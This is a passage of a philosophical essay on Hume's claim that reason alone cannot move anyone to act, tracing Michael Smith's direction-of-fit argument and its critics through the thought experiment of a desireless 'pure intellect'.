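# Can reason alone move a mind to act? Hume's thesis and the idea of a pure intellect

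## What Hume argued and what the Humean theory now says

The Scottish philosopher David Hume (1711–1776) held that reason discovers what is true and false but never moves anyone to act by itself. Only passion does that, and by passion he meant desires, aversions and emotions of every kind. The modern descendant of his thesis is the Humean theory of motivation (the Humean theory, for short). On this view, every action requires both a belief and a desire, and no belief can take the desire's place. If that is right, a mind with perfect knowledge but no desires would seem unable to act.

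Suppose two people in an upstairs room learn that the house is on fire. Both know where the stairs are, how fast the smoke is spreading, and that anyone who stays will die. One runs, but the other stays in his chair because he does not care whether he lives, or about anything else the fire will destroy. A Humean accepts this description and says that the two differ in what they want, and that learning more facts about the fire would not remove the difference. An opponent replies that the man in the chair has missed something, perhaps that the fire is a reason to leave, and that anyone who fully understood it would get up.

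In this debate, a belief is a state of taking something to be true, and it should change when the evidence is against it. A desire is a state of having something as a goal. Philosophers use the word broadly, so both a craving for a cigarette and a quiet, lifelong concern for one's children count as desires. An instrumental desire is for something as a means, and a final desire is for something for its own sake. Hume illustrates the difference in *Concerning Moral Sentiment*, an appendix to a book of 1751, with a man who exercises. When asked why, the man says he wants to keep his health. When asked why he wants health, he says that sickness is painful, but he can't say why he hates pain. Hume thought that every such chain must end in something people want for its own sake, and that reason has no part in fixing where it ends.

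Hume was writing about reason as a faculty, but the word also refers to reasons for acting, which are of two kinds. A motivating reason is what moved an agent to act, and a normative reason is what counts in favour of acting. Most of us would say that the fire gave both people in the room a normative reason to leave, though it moved only one of them. The essay *Moral Motivation* sets out an argument that you have a normative reason only where you have a motivating one. If you should do a thing, you can do it freely, and nobody can do a thing freely without some motivation for it. It would follow that the man in the chair has no normative reason to leave, which is hard to accept. The weak point is probably the word "can", since a man with no wish to stand up is still able to stand up in the sense that matters to advice. The Humean theory is about what moves people, so a Humean may hold any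 of several views about what people ought to do.

The man in the chair may still want to sit, say, or to be left in peace. If we removed all his desires but left his knowledge and powers of inference as they were, he would be a pure intellect, an imagined mind that has beliefs and can reason but has no desires.

### Reasoning steers an impulse that is already there

Hume made his case in *A Treatise of Human Nature*, whose first two books came out in 1739. The section *Of the influencing motives of the will* begins with a view he found in nearly all moral philosophy, that passion and reason fight for control of a person. He set out to prove that reason alone can never be a motive, and that it can never oppose passion in directing the will. His claim about motives was less new than it sounds. Even leading rationalists such as Samuel Clarke and Ralph Cudworth agreed that something beyond pure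 reason must engage the passions, according to a review of the Hume scholar Elizabeth Radcliffe's *Hume, Passion, and Action* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. Hume was more original in applying the point to self-control. If reason can arouse a passion only with the help of some inclination, then restraining a passion must also depend on one.

Hume first divides reasoning into two kinds and considers each in turn. Rachel Cohon named this the "Divide and Conquer" argument, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *David Hume* notes. Demonstrative reasoning compares ideas, as in mathematics, while probable reasoning uses experience to discover causes and effects. If neither kind can start an action, reason alone cannot start one.

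Hume's example of demonstrative reasoning is a merchant adding up his accounts with a customer. The sum is the same whether or not anybody cares about it. The merchant wants to know it so that he can learn which single payment will have the same effect, in clearing his debt or going to market, as all the separate items together. So arithmetic affects what he does only by correcting his judgments about causes and effects, and he cares about these only because he already wants to settle up.

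Causal reasoning works in much the same way. A person expects pain or pleasure from some object and feels averse to it or drawn to it. The feeling then extends to whatever would help them avoid or obtain the object, and they use reasoning to trace these connections. When the reasoning changes, the action changes, so someone escaping a fire who learns that the back stairs are clear will take them. But the prospect of being burned motivates the escape, and the reasoning determines the route. Hume supports this with the case in which a cause and its effect both leave us indifferent. Then, he says, "it can never in the least concern us to know" that the one produces the other.

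The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hume's Moral Philosophy* describes this argument as largely empirical. That seems right, since Hume asks readers to look at cases and agree that a desire was there beforehand. In *If Not Non-Cognitivism, Then What?*, Pigden recast the argument in numbered premises and found a gap between two of them. He accepts that beliefs about causes cannot move us if we are indifferent to both the causes and the effects. Hume needs the stronger claim that such beliefs cannot move us unless they point the way to something we already desire, and Pigden denies that this follows. Suppose you are watching television and someone mentions that there is beer in the fridge. You had no desire for beer a moment ago, and now you do. You were not indifferent to beer, but you had only a disposition to acquire a desire for it on hearing that some was near. A taste for chocolate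 is likewise a tendency to want chocolate when it turns up, rather than a standing project of eating a certain amount.

Pigden also gives counterexamples for demonstration. Bertrand Russell began Euclid at eleven and compared it to first love. Thomas Hobbes, at forty, came across a copy of Euclid open at the theorem of Pythagoras, declared it impossible, followed the proof back step by step and fell in love with geometry. Both men came away with new desires. Russell wanted to prove the axioms as well as the theorems, and Hobbes wanted to square the circle and build a deductive science of politics. Pigden argues that neither man was looking for a means to something he already wanted.

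A Humean can answer that both of them were already curious, and Hume did count curiosity among the passions. Pigden concedes that most people do not react to Euclid this way, and that these two must therefore have had some unusual tendency. The examples are therefore evidence against the idea that a desire always has to come first, but they do not show that a belief could move a mind with no leanings at all, which is what a pure intellect might be.

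Hume's two kinds of reasoning may not cover everything. It is not obvious where the belief that cruelty is wrong belongs, or the belief that one ought to leave a burning house. Pigden complains that philosophers who use the argument to show that moral opinions are not real beliefs beg the question, because they leave moral opinions off the list of beliefs before finding that nothing on the list can move us. A rationalist can accept all of Hume's cases and say that he failed to examine beliefs about reasons.

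### What cannot push cannot push back

Hume next argues that reason cannot restrain a passion either. Only an opposing impulse can do that, he says, and if reason could supply one, that impulse acting alone would produce an action. He thinks he has already shown that reason cannot produce one. In this passage he writes that reason "is, and ought only to be the slave of the passions".

The argument depends entirely on the claim that reason produces no impulse. It also assumes, as in mechanics, that only a force can check a force, and this does not fit one of Hume's own examples very well. A man longs for a piece of fruit because he thinks it delicious, and the longing stops when somebody convinces him that it is not. Reasoning has removed the opinion on which his desire depended, and he does not walk to the orchard as he otherwise would have. Hume comments that the passion here yields without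 any opposition, so there was no combat. But he had also written that reason is incapable of "preventing volition", and in this case it seems to have done so. His narrower claim, that reason cannot outweigh a desire that rests on no mistake, is easier to defend. The man in the chair is indifferent without being mistaken about any of the facts, so correcting errors will not move him.

### A passion copies nothing

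Hume's third argument rests on his account of truth rather than on forces and impulses. Truth, for Hume, is agreement between an idea and the thing it copies. A passion is an "original existence" and copies nothing. When I am angry, he says, I no more refer to something else than when I am thirsty, sick, or more than five feet tall. A passion therefore cannot contradict the truth, and since reason is concerned only with truth and falsehood, a passion cannot contradict reason either.

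Hume allows that a passion can loosely be called unreasonable when someone fears a thing that does not exist, or chooses means that will not achieve his end. In both cases the fault lies in a false judgement that accompanies the passion. For Hume, a passion that involves no false judgement is not contrary to reason, however extreme it is. He says it is not contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the whole world to a scratch on one's finger, or to choose one's own ruin to spare a stranger the least uneasiness. Such preferences may still be hateful, but in his view the objection to them has to come from feeling. Scholars disagree about whether he thought that reason at least requires people to take the means to their own ends. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that he neither asserts nor denies this.

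Defenders of Hume can grant the objection that anger is about something, such as a friend's betrayal. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Radcliffe rejects the charge that Hume overlooked this, and the argument does not need the comparison with being tall. A wish for rain does represent rain, but the wish is not false on a dry day, whereas the belief that it is raining is. Philosophers still use this version of the premise. They now describe it as a difference in direction of fit, meaning that a belief is supposed to match the world and a desire is for the world to match it. Michael Smith built the best-known modern argument for the Humean theory on this difference.

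The inference from the premise is more doubtful. A blush is neither true nor false, but the belief that one has said something stupid can cause a blush. So the fact that reason cannot assess a passion as true or false does not show that a belief cannot cause one. When Hume returned to the argument in Book 3, he concluded that reason cannot produce or prevent an action "by contradicting or approving of it", which leaves open whether reason can do so in some other way.

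### Calm passions

Hume held that reason never resists passion, so he had to explain the common experience of being pulled one way by temptation and the other way by good sense. He argued that this good sense is itself a quiet passion. Reasoning usually involves no noticeable emotion, and neither do certain desires, which we know more by their effects than by how they feel. Because the two feel alike, people mistake the desire for reasoning.

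Hume lists two sorts of calm desire: instincts such as benevolence, resentment, the love of life and kindness to children, and a general appetite for good and aversion to evil, "consider'd merely as such". In his later *Dissertation on the Passions*, he gives everyday examples. We say that a man works hard at his profession "from reason", but a calm desire for a fortune moves him. We also say that someone keeps to justice from reason, but he acts from a calm regard for the public good or for his reputation. Whether a passion is calm depends largely on distance. We avoid a remote evil "from reason", but the same evil close at hand fills us with horror.

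Hume argues that a calm passion can be strong. A passion that has become a settled principle of action commonly causes no agitation, because everything else in the mind has given way to it. He describes what people call strength of mind as the calm passions prevailing over the violent ones, though nobody manages this every time.

On this account, a mind could have many motives without any agitation, so calmness is not evidence of a pure intellect. A surgeon who feels nothing while operating, or a strategist who feels nothing while weighing casualties, may be acting on a desire as strong as any rage.

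It is also unclear what would count against this account. If nobody can feel a calm passion, and Hume infers it from what the person does, then any case of acting on reason alone can be redescribed as a case of calm desire. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews notes that critics have occasionally dismissed the Humean theory as a mere tautology, and a theory that fitted every possible case would deserve that label. The best reply is that a desire is supposed to explain more than a single act, and that the suspicion would be fair if it didn't. For example, someone with a calm desire for a fortune should also be pleased by a rise in pay, and should change jobs if a better one comes up.

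The general appetite for good raises a separate difficulty, which Pigden takes from Hume's contemporary Thomas Reid. To want their own good over a whole life, people must first believe that they last through time and can fare well or badly. Nobody is born with those beliefs, so the desire can't be innate. People also don't usually want their long-run good for the sake of something further. Acquiring certain beliefs therefore seems to bring a new final desire with it, and Hume can hardly give up this desire, since he uses it to explain prudence.

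### "Perfectly inert"

The phrase that readers most often take as Hume's summary comes from *Moral Distinctions not deriv'd from Reason*, in Book 3 of the *Treatise* (1740). Hume says there that he has already proved that reason is "perfectly inert" and can never prevent or produce "any action or affection". He wanted this as a premise to show that moral opinions cannot be conclusions of reason alone, since moral opinions do influence people, who often hold back from an action because they think it unjust. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that, on this view, purely rational beings without feelings, if there are any, could not tell virtue from vice.

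Taken literally, the phrase goes beyond what Hume had shown, because it covers affections as well as actions and so implies that reason cannot even arouse a desire. Yet four paragraphs later he says that reason can influence conduct in two ways: by showing us the means of satisfying a passion we have, and by exciting a passion when it informs us that a suitable object exists. Later in the same section he allows that judgement may be the "mediate cause" of an action, by prompting or directing a passion. It is hard to see how reason could excite or prompt a passion if it is perfectly inert.

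In the same section, Hume answers rationalists who held that moral truths must govern the will of every rational being, God included. He replies that knowing virtue is different from conforming the will to it. The rationalists would have to prove that such knowledge leads the will to conform in every well-disposed mind, however different from ours. They could not prove this by thought alone, because only experience teaches what causes what. Hume writes that we "ought never to extend" such influence "beyond experience".

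If only experience can show that moral knowledge moves a will, then Hume too needs experience to show that no belief does. Sandis, in *Hume and the Debate on 'Motivating Reasons'*, sees a tension between the Humean theory and Hume's own account of causation, and quotes his statement that "any thing may produce any thing". Radcliffe, in *Hume on the Nature of Morality*, has a good answer. Hume meant that we need experience to match effects with causes, and she thinks his principle that nothing active can be founded on something inactive also rests on experience. A Humean can defend the claim that reason is inactive in the same way, since Hume argued for it largely from cases. Daniel Shaw argued similarly in the journal *Hume Studies* that it is logically possible for a bare belief to produce behaviour, but that this never in fact happens. These answers keep Hume consistent, but they limit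 his claim to a generalisation about human beings, since he had no experience of pure intellects. To say what such a mind would do, we need an argument from what beliefs and desires are, and modern Humeans have looked for one.

### Whether a belief about coming pleasure can produce a desire

Scholars disagree about how much Hume meant to deny. One side relies mainly on *Of the influence of belief*, in Book 1, where Hume calls pain and pleasure the chief spring of everything the mind does and asks when the mere thought of them can move us. If only felt pain moved us, we would walk into every disaster we foresaw. If every passing thought of pain did, we would never have a moment's peace. Hume says that nature chose a middle course, in which idle thoughts have no such power but an idea we believe is nearly as lively as an actual feeling and has "a like influence on the passions". Read literally,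 this means that a person's belief that the fire will burn him produces fear and a wish to get out, and the passage doesn't mention a prior desire not to be burned.

Cohon is the best-known defender of this reading. *Reason, Morality, and Hume's "Active Principles"* (2008), Radcliffe's commentary on Cohon's book, describes the resulting view that reason alone does not motivate, but beliefs and passions do. This reading takes "reason" to name the activity of comparing ideas and separates that activity from its results, just as a letter may hurt someone even though printing it hurts nobody. Sandis reaches a similar view by stressing that belief, for Hume, is a kind of feeling. On this account, Hume thought that only beliefs reached by reason alone were inert.

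Radcliffe defends the traditional reading of Hume. On this reading, as Paxman (2021) summarizes it in *Hume, Passion, and Action by Elizabeth Radcliffe (review)*, neither reasoning nor the beliefs it produces generate any impulse. Radcliffe therefore has to explain what produces a desire when someone foresees a pleasure, and she uses the example of a cold drink on a hot day. I want the drink in front of me because I have enjoyed cold drinks before. That enjoyment gave me a desire for things of that sort, and I infer that this drink is one of them. The past pleasure produces the desire, and the belief only extends it to a new object.

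Her earlier article, *The inertness of reason and Hume's legacy* (2012), concedes that the rival view is consistent with one way of reading the *Treatise*, and bases its case on Hume's later works. In the *Dissertation*, Hume says that reason has influence only so far as it "touches some passion or affection". In the appendix of 1751, he calls reason "cool and disengaged" and says that taste, the capacity to take pleasure or pain in things, is the first spring of desire. The *Dissertation* line does little to decide between the two readings, because Cohon could say that a belief about coming pain touches a passion. The line about taste is better evidence for Radcliffe. Her reading of the *Treatise* is harder to defend than Cohon's, because she has to treat "the prospect of pleasure" as shorthand for a pleasure already felt, while Cohon can take the chapter on belief literally.

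The readings agree about a mind that has never felt pleasure or pain. In Hume's theory every simple idea copies an earlier impression, so a mind that had never felt pain would have no idea of pain and could not believe that any was coming. On either reading, it would get no desires from pain or from beliefs about pain. The readings differ over a mind that, contrary to Hume's theory of ideas, was constructed with a full understanding of pain and the belief that pain is coming, though it has never felt any. If beliefs about pain are active, as Cohon's Hume holds, this mind would want to avoid the pain. If only felt pain is active, it would believe that pain was coming but do nothing to avoid it. The readings also differ over someone who once enjoyed things, no longer can, and knows it. On Cohon's reading, this person has no belief in a coming pleasure from which a desire could arise. On Radcliffe's,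 earlier enjoyment has already produced a desire for the things themselves, and that desire might outlast the enjoyment, although Hume did say that desire and aversion vanish as soon as pain and pleasure are taken away.

A mind that cannot feel pleasure or pain could still have desires, however. A few paragraphs after that last remark, Hume mentions passions that come from "a natural impulse or instinct, which is perfectly unaccountable", such as hunger, lust, and the wish that our enemies be punished and our friends be happy. These passions do not arise from pleasure or pain, though satisfying them brings pleasure and thwarting them brings pain. A mind that felt neither could in principle still have an instinct to see its friends do well, and would act on it, so a pure intellect must lack these instincts too.

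### Two claims under one name

Present-day Humeans are stricter than Cohon's Hume. When asked whether believing that something will be pleasant is enough to move a person, Pogge (2007) gave the standard Humean reply that it is enough only if the person desires the pleasure. That reply can express either of two claims, and treating them as one causes a good deal of confusion.

The weaker claim is that every action needs a desire. Someone who denies it thinks that a belief can lead straight to action. On this view, to use Radcliffe's example from William & Mary's *Philosophy professor examines passion versus reason*, believing it is raining could make me take an umbrella without any desire, even the desire to stay dry. The stronger claim is that reasoning alone cannot create a desire, so each new desire that a person reasons his way to depends on one he already had.

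One can accept the weaker claim and reject the stronger, as an example from Pigden shows. I come to believe that a certain step will save me from ruin, and this belief gives me a desire to take it. I then work out how to take it, form a desire to do what that requires, and do it. A desire directly produces the action, as the weaker claim requires, but the chain starts with only a belief. In Pigden's image, the belief can be the action's grandmother but not its mother. If beliefs ever produce desires in this way, reason is not the slave of the passions. *The inertness of reason and Hume's legacy* makes the same distinction and holds that modern Humeans are committed to both claims. On Cohon's reading, Hume accepts at most the weaker one.

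The two claims need different defences. Smith uses direction of fit to argue that action needs a desire, but even there "needs" is ambiguous. Sandis warns against confusing what moves a person with a condition that must hold for it to move him, a mistake that Socrates already complains of in Plato's *Phaedo*. It might be true both that a person with no desires would not leave a burning house and that what moves people to leave is the belief that it is burning. Neil Sinhababu gives the most thorough recent defence of the claim about the origin of desires. He holds that reasoning yields a new desire only if a desire was among its starting points.

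The disposition to acquire desires is the most direct threat to that claim. A Humean could count such dispositions as desires. Paxman reports that Radcliffe describes Hume's instincts as dispositions "to acquire passions for particular objects", and Hume himself counted instincts among the passions. But the more a Humean broadens "desire" to cover whatever in a mind makes a belief take effect, the less the theory excludes. If "desire" covers only states that set something to be brought about, it leaves out the taste for beer and the susceptibility to Euclid, and Pigden's examples stand.

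Which of the claims are true determines whether thinking could ever get the man in the burning house out of his chair. If both are true, a pure intellect can go on learning forever without coming to want anything, and it never acts. If action needs a desire but reasoning can create one, a pure intellect is inactive only until it reaches a conclusion that gives it a desire, and it is then no longer a pure intellect. While the mind is still inactive, an observer could not tell from its behavior which kind of mind it is.

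## Why a belief is said to be unable to set a goal

Hume argued from human cases, but Michael Smith starts from what it is to act for a reason, so his argument, if it succeeds, holds for any agent. He presented it in a *Mind* article, "The Humean Theory of Motivation" (1987), and again in his book *The Moral Problem* (1994). Much later work on the subject either relies on this argument or tries to refute it.

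The thesis he wanted to establish is precise. Let φ be something a person might do, such as running down the stairs. She has a motivating reason to φ if and only if there is some ψ that she desires to do, and she believes that she would ψ if she were to φ. In the burning house, ψ might be getting out alive. Smith (2004), in *On Humeans, Anti-Humeans, and Motivation*, a reprinted reply to a critic, calls this thesis definitive of the Humean theory. His argument for it is short:

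1. To have a motivating reason is, among other things, to have a goal.
2. To have a goal is to be in a state that the world must fit.
3. A belief must fit the world, whereas the world must fit a desire.
4. So the goal in any motivating reason comes from a desire.

The words "among other things" leave room for the belief about means, which Humeans have always thought necessary as well.

The contrast in the third premise goes back to a story in Elizabeth Anscombe's *Intention* (1957). A man goes shopping with a list, and a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. The two lists might be identical. But if the man's list has butter on it and he comes home with margarine, the mistake is in what he bought, and he can't correct it by changing the list. If the detective wrote "butter" when the man bought margarine, the mistake is in the detective's record.

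"Must" is a metaphor here, since nothing obliges the world to match a shopping list. Smith replaced it with a rough description of how each state behaves. A belief that p tends to disappear when the person who holds it has a perception that not-p. A desire that p tends to endure despite the same perception, and it disposes the person to bring it about that p. Smith deliberately kept words like "ought" out of these definitions. Law (2007) explains in *The Irrelevance of Direction of Fit* that Smith planned to use belief and desire to analyse judgements about what we ought to do, and the analysis would have been circular if their definitions already contained "ought".

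Suppose the person running from the fire wants to be outside. She sees that she is still on the landing, but her desire survives this perception and disposes her to keep moving. She also believes that the back stairs are clear. When she opens the door and sees thick smoke, she loses that belief at once and turns towards the front stairs, still wanting to be outside. If she had no state that behaved as this desire does, her beliefs would still change correctly with what she saw, and she would know that one staircase was blocked and the other was filling with smoke. But none of these changes would incline her towards the street rather than the landing, and on Smith's account that is why she would stay where she was.

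### Whether the argument reaches the real dispute

If you asked the woman why she ran, she would mention the fire, not her state of mind. Jonathan Dancy and others conclude that motivating reasons are the considerations people act on, and that Smith was wrong to treat them as psychological states. In *Rethinking the Moral Problem*, Smith (2024) grants that considerations do motivate in a sense. When someone helps a stranger in need, the stranger's need is in the foreground, because the helper attends to it. The desire to help people in need stays in the background and, together with a belief about how to help, causes the action. Smith adds that some agents can't deliberate, so they have no foreground and only background states can explain what they do. This seems enough to save the first premise, but it doesn't show that the background must contain a desire. The other premises are meant to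 show that.

In a more damaging reply, published in *Mind* within the year, Pettit (1987) objected in *Humeans, anti-humeans, and motivation* that Smith had missed the central issue between the two sides, and that his arguments would not settle it in the Humeans' favour. Pigden's chain from belief to desire to action would satisfy Smith's conclusion, and so would a man who comes to believe that he ought to visit his father in hospital, then wants to go, and then goes. May (2013), in *Because I Believe It's the Right Thing to Do*, places the dispute at an earlier step, where the question is whether a belief about what one ought to do must connect with a motive that was already there. Humeans insist that it must, and rationalists allow the belief a more independent role. Thomas Nagel would call the man's wish a motivated desire, one that exists because of a judgement, and the numbered premises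 do not exclude such desires.

Smith requires the desire and the belief to be distinct states, but that does not rule out the belief causing the desire. Two states can be distinct, in the sense that either could exist without the other, even if one regularly causes the other, as fire causes smoke. So the argument, if it is sound, supports only the weaker of the two Humean claims, that every action needs a desire.

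### Beliefs that stay and desires that go

Sobel and Copp (2001), in *Against direction of fit accounts of belief and desire*, challenge Smith's definitions of belief and desire by describing people whose states don't behave as the definitions require. Fred sees black clouds coming and agrees that it looks like rain, but he remains sure that it will stay dry. Nicole admits that the evil in the world makes it appear that there is no God, but she still believes in one. Jim will not let any appearance shake his conviction that 2 + 2 = 4. All three states persist despite contrary appearances, yet Jim's is clearly a belief and not a wish.

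Desires can fail the test too. Sue supports the San Francisco 49ers football team, but whenever they start losing she stops caring whether they win. Her desire lapses when she perceives that it is unfulfilled, which is how a belief is supposed to behave. Smith had suggested that a desire that doesn't fit the test might show itself in betting. Someone who wants p should be willing to buy a ticket in a lottery that offers p as a prize. Sobel and Copp answer that Sue wanted her team to beat its opponents in a contest, which a lottery cannot award.

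Law also cites real cases, such as the many patients psychiatrists have documented whose delusions resist correction. A person standing somewhere high but solid can believe he is about to fall while plainly perceiving what holds him up. Amartya Sen reported that Indian women typically rated their own health higher than men rated theirs, although it was no better. Sen suggests that the women were content with poor health because they knew care was less available to them. In Law's terms, their desire for good care went out of existence when they saw they would not get it.

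Smith's definitions concern only what beliefs and desires tend to do, and Law argues on Smith's behalf that a tendency can be present without showing itself. A lump of sugar is still soluble even if it fails to dissolve in water already saturated with sugar. Similarly, a delusion might have a tendency to lapse that something in the patient's condition blocks.

Law doesn't think this is enough, because some healthy beliefs seem to have no such tendency. He imagines drawing two lines on a blackboard, measuring them to confirm they are equal, and then adding the arrowheads of the Müller-Lyer illusion. The lines now look unequal, but he still believes, without wavering, that they are equal. Sobel and Copp give a similar example of a driver on a hot, dry road that appears to have puddles ahead. An experienced driver has no tendency to conclude that the road is wet.

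A defender can reply that the driver would change her mind if she felt the tyres slide, so perhaps a belief tends to lapse only when its owner trusts a contrary perception. But to trust a perception is to believe that things are as they appear. Sobel and Copp argue that the definition therefore faces a dilemma. If the state that makes a belief lapse is only an appearance, the definition gives the wrong result about the driver. If that state is a belief, the definition is circular, because it uses the notion of belief to define belief.

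They consider two ways to avoid the problem and reject both. The first is to treat the new state as a perception that the person takes as evidence against p, but taking something as evidence is itself believing something about it. The second is to leave the nature of the new state open and define a belief that p as any state that tends to give way to another with the content not-p. An intention to visit Paris would then count as a belief, because it tends to give way to a new desire not to go. So would a desire to see Paris, because it tends to disappear once a person becomes settled and content with never having seen it.

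How much the circle matters depends on what Smith needed. Lloyd Humberstone read him as distinguishing belief from desire, not analysing belief from scratch. On that reading, Smith can mention beliefs in drawing the distinction. Sobel and Copp disagree with Humberstone about Smith's aims, but they allow that beliefs and desires may still have different functional roles, meaning different patterns of causes and effects. They expect each to have several roles, including one in inference, as Smith acknowledged in a footnote. This is probably the best form of the view, but it makes the third premise less useful. If belief consists of a cluster of roles, it is no longer obvious that a state playing most of them could never move someone to act.

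### One phrase with several meanings

Mary Clayton Coleman argues that the basic weakness lies in the phrase "direction of fit", because no single conception of it meets Smith's needs at every stage of his argument. The difficulty appears when we put his dispositional definition back into the second premise. Having a goal would then mean being in a state that tends to endure while p is unfulfilled and that disposes its owner to bring p about. Smith accepts this, and infers that having a goal must be a disposition to realise it.

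Warren Quinn imagined a man who fits that description, and Holton (2009), in *Belief/Desire Psychology & The Humean Theory of Motivation*, uses the example in teaching. The man is disposed to turn on any radio he sees is off, though he doesn't want to hear music or news and sees nothing good about radios being on. It seems strange to say that he desires working radios or has them as a goal. Smith's argument moves from having a goal to having a certain disposition, and from there to having a desire. The last step works only if the disposition is enough for a desire, so Smith has to accept that the radio man has one, even if he replies that a goal requires more than a disposition.

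We can instead read "fit" as a standard of success, as in the story of the shopping list. The second premise is then very plausible, because a goal is something one can fail to reach. But we can't infer what a state can cause from the standard for judging it. The belief that the house is on fire is judged by whether it matches the facts, yet it might still make someone run downstairs without the help of a desire.

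Some philosophers still prefer a reading in terms of standards. Kissine (2007) reports John Searle's view that the mind is responsible for the failure of fit when a belief is false, and the world is responsible when a desire is unfulfilled. This is still a metaphor, and Gregory (2012), in *Changing direction on direction of fit*, offers a more exact account. He argues that beliefs are states that we have reason to change in light of the world, while desires are states that give us reason to change the world. Paar (2025), in *Normative Direction of Fit in Fitting Attitude Theories of Value*, quotes Gregory's definition of desire: a state is a desire that p if, when p is not the case, it gives its owner a subjective reason (roughly, a reason from the person's own point of view) to make it the case.

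This version refers to the fact that p is not the case, not to anybody's perception of it, so the case of the driver and her puddles no longer counts against it. It also seems to give the right answer about Quinn's man, whose disposition gives him no reason to touch the radio. Sobel and Copp had objected in advance to any normative account. They think that a state has its norms because it is a belief or a desire, much as murder is wrong because of what sort of killing it is, so the norms can't be what makes it one or the other. Gregory replies to them, but the worry is hard to dismiss. It is still unclear why wanting to be outside gives the woman a reason to move when the disposition to turn on radios gives the man none.

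Even a perfect account of how belief and desire differ in direction of fit might not help the Humean. Bromwich (2009), in *Clearing conceptual space for cognitivist motivational internalism*, asks why we should accept that a desire is the only state the world must fit. A belief might have a desire's direction of fit as well as its own, a state philosophers call a besire. Smith rejects the idea as "plain incoherent", because the same perception would have to both end the state and leave it in place.

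Law thinks this answer fails once we describe the difference in terms of norms. Suppose he offers you a vast sum of money if you can believe that pixies are marching along the nearest wall. If you manage it, you ought to drop the belief because of the evidence, and you ought to keep it because of the money. There is no contradiction, because the two "oughts" are of different kinds. We typically judge beliefs by the evidence, and desires by prudence and morality. Both kinds of norm could apply to a single state, so Law concludes that direction of fit is irrelevant to whether the Humean theory is true.

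Defenders of Smith can fairly object that the pixie belief doesn't move anyone to act, so Law has shown that two sets of norms can apply to one state, but not that a belief can set a goal. But Smith claimed that such a belief is impossible. If the normative reading doesn't exclude it, and the dispositional reading excludes it only with definitions that misclassify Jim and Sue, then the third premise needs more support than he gave it.

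### The charge of triviality

The radio man example also raises the question of how broadly Humeans can use the word "desire". PhilPapers' *Desire and Motivation* notes that philosophers often use it as a technical term for any mental state that motivates. Mark Platts and G. F. Schueler saw a danger in this. People often seem to do things they don't want to do, such as getting out of bed, cleaning the kitchen, or keeping a promise that has become burdensome. If the Humean replies that they must have wanted to, in some broad sense, because they did it, the theory becomes true by definition.

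Suppose a pure intellect left a burning house, and we could find nothing in its mind except the belief that it ought to leave. A Humean who used "desire" broadly enough to cover this case would say it had a desire to leave, but the only evidence for the desire would be that it left. A rationalist could agree and still hold that reason alone can move a mind to act.

Gregory shows in *How Verbal Reports of Desire May Mislead* that Humeans can explain everyday cases without stretching the word "desire". "I don't want to go to the dentist" can mean that I have no desire to go, or that I have a desire not to go, and the second is compatible with also wanting to go. We also tend not to mention desires that are weak or too obvious. Most people might, if they considered it, have a faint desire to eat their car for the iron in it, but they never mention it. In *Might desires be beliefs about normative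 reasons for action?*, he describes a woman with terrible teeth who insists that she doesn't want to see the dentist, then gets into a taxi and tells the driver that she wants to go to the dentist. It would be uncharitable to say that she has contradicted herself.

These points remove an objection, but they are not evidence that a desire is present whenever someone acts from duty. A Humean who claims that it is needs signs of the desire other than the action it is supposed to explain, as with Hume's calm passions. Gregory separates desire from motivation for a related reason. If they were the same, "only desires motivate" would mean that only motivations motivate. He compares a desire to beer, which can make people drunk but doesn't always do so. A smoker who can't get herself to quit may still say, when asked, that she would prefer to stop, and her frustration is a sign that she has a desire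 to quit, even though it isn't making her do so.

Neil Sinhababu builds a theory on signs of this kind. He holds that someone who wants something also tends to enjoy the thought of getting it and to notice whatever is relevant to it. His dissertation, *A treatise of humean nature*, defends the Humean theory as the better explanation of how people deliberate, including in cases its opponents thought it could not explain. If the man who visits his father shows none of these signs but goes anyway, that should count against the theory.

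A substantive version also needs the stronger Humean claim that reasoning produces new desires only from old ones. Sinhababu defends this claim as the Desire-Out, Desire-In principle in *The Humean Theory of Motivation Reformulated and Defended*. He pairs it with the proposition that action requires a desire and no other mental state except a belief about means. The principle goes further than Smith's argument, and a rationalist can't accept it just by redefining a word. Anyone who thinks that moral judgements are beliefs that motivate by themselves has to reject this version, even if it is offered only as a contingent truth.

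The added content makes the account less general. Pleasure and attention accompany desire in human beings, but Sinhababu treats them as contingent features, and a different sort of creature might pursue things without them. Evidence about how people deliberate is likewise limited to human beings. *What the Humean Theory of Motivation Gets Wrong* raises a related objection to Humeans generally, that desires themselves may be able to motivate only through features they have contingently. If so, the fact that a belief doesn't motivate by its nature would not distinguish it from a desire.

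### A claim about every possible mind

Smith's argument has no such limit. Its premises concern what it is to have a reason, a goal, a belief or a desire, so if they are true, they hold for any mind, whether animal, angel or machine. Hume warned against extending claims about the will beyond experience, but this argument doesn't rely on experience. However, it extends only the weaker Humean claim to every mind, and it leaves open whether a pure intellect could reason its way into a desire.

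Smith applies the same account to thinking. In *Rethinking the Moral Problem*, he says that a philosopher begins to reflect because of a curious desire to find out what reflection alone can establish, and a belief that attending to the question is the way to do it. Attending to a question is an action, so it needs a goal just as running downstairs does. If he is right about this, a pure intellect in the burning house would not try to work out whether it ought to leave.

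## States that are belief and desire at once

Smith assumes that a belief and a desire are always two separate states. Some of his opponents deny this, starting from ordinary cases like this one. A woman leaving the burning house stops to help an old neighbour who can't manage the stairs. Another tenant passes the same man a moment later and keeps going, though he would answer any question about the neighbour's legs or the speed of the fire just as she would. A Humean says that the two tenants share a belief but only the woman has a desire to help. John McDowell, in papers of 1978 and 1979, argued instead that when a virtuous person sees what a situation calls for, she is already moved to do it. We can add that the woman wanted to help, but on McDowell's view this only acknowledges that she saw the man's need in a way that moved her, while the other tenant did not see it in quite that way.

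J. E. J. Altham coined the word "besire" in 1986 for the state the woman seems to be in. Edwards (2011) notes in *The Many Faces of Besire Theory* that David McNaughton called it Janus-like, after the Roman god with two faces. A besire has to be a single state, because a Humean could accept a belief and a desire that happened to occur together if either could occur alone.

If McDowell is right, a pure intellect would lack not only the motivation to act, as we usually imagine, but also some of the knowledge a person has. Without desires, it would have no state that was both a belief and a desire, so even with every measurement of the scene, it could not see the neighbour's need as the woman sees it.

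### Two directions, two contents

Smith objected that a single perception would have to both end a besire and leave it in place. If the woman's belief that the neighbour is safe and her desire that he be safe were one state, seeing that he was not safe would have to end that state as a belief but leave it in place as a desire.

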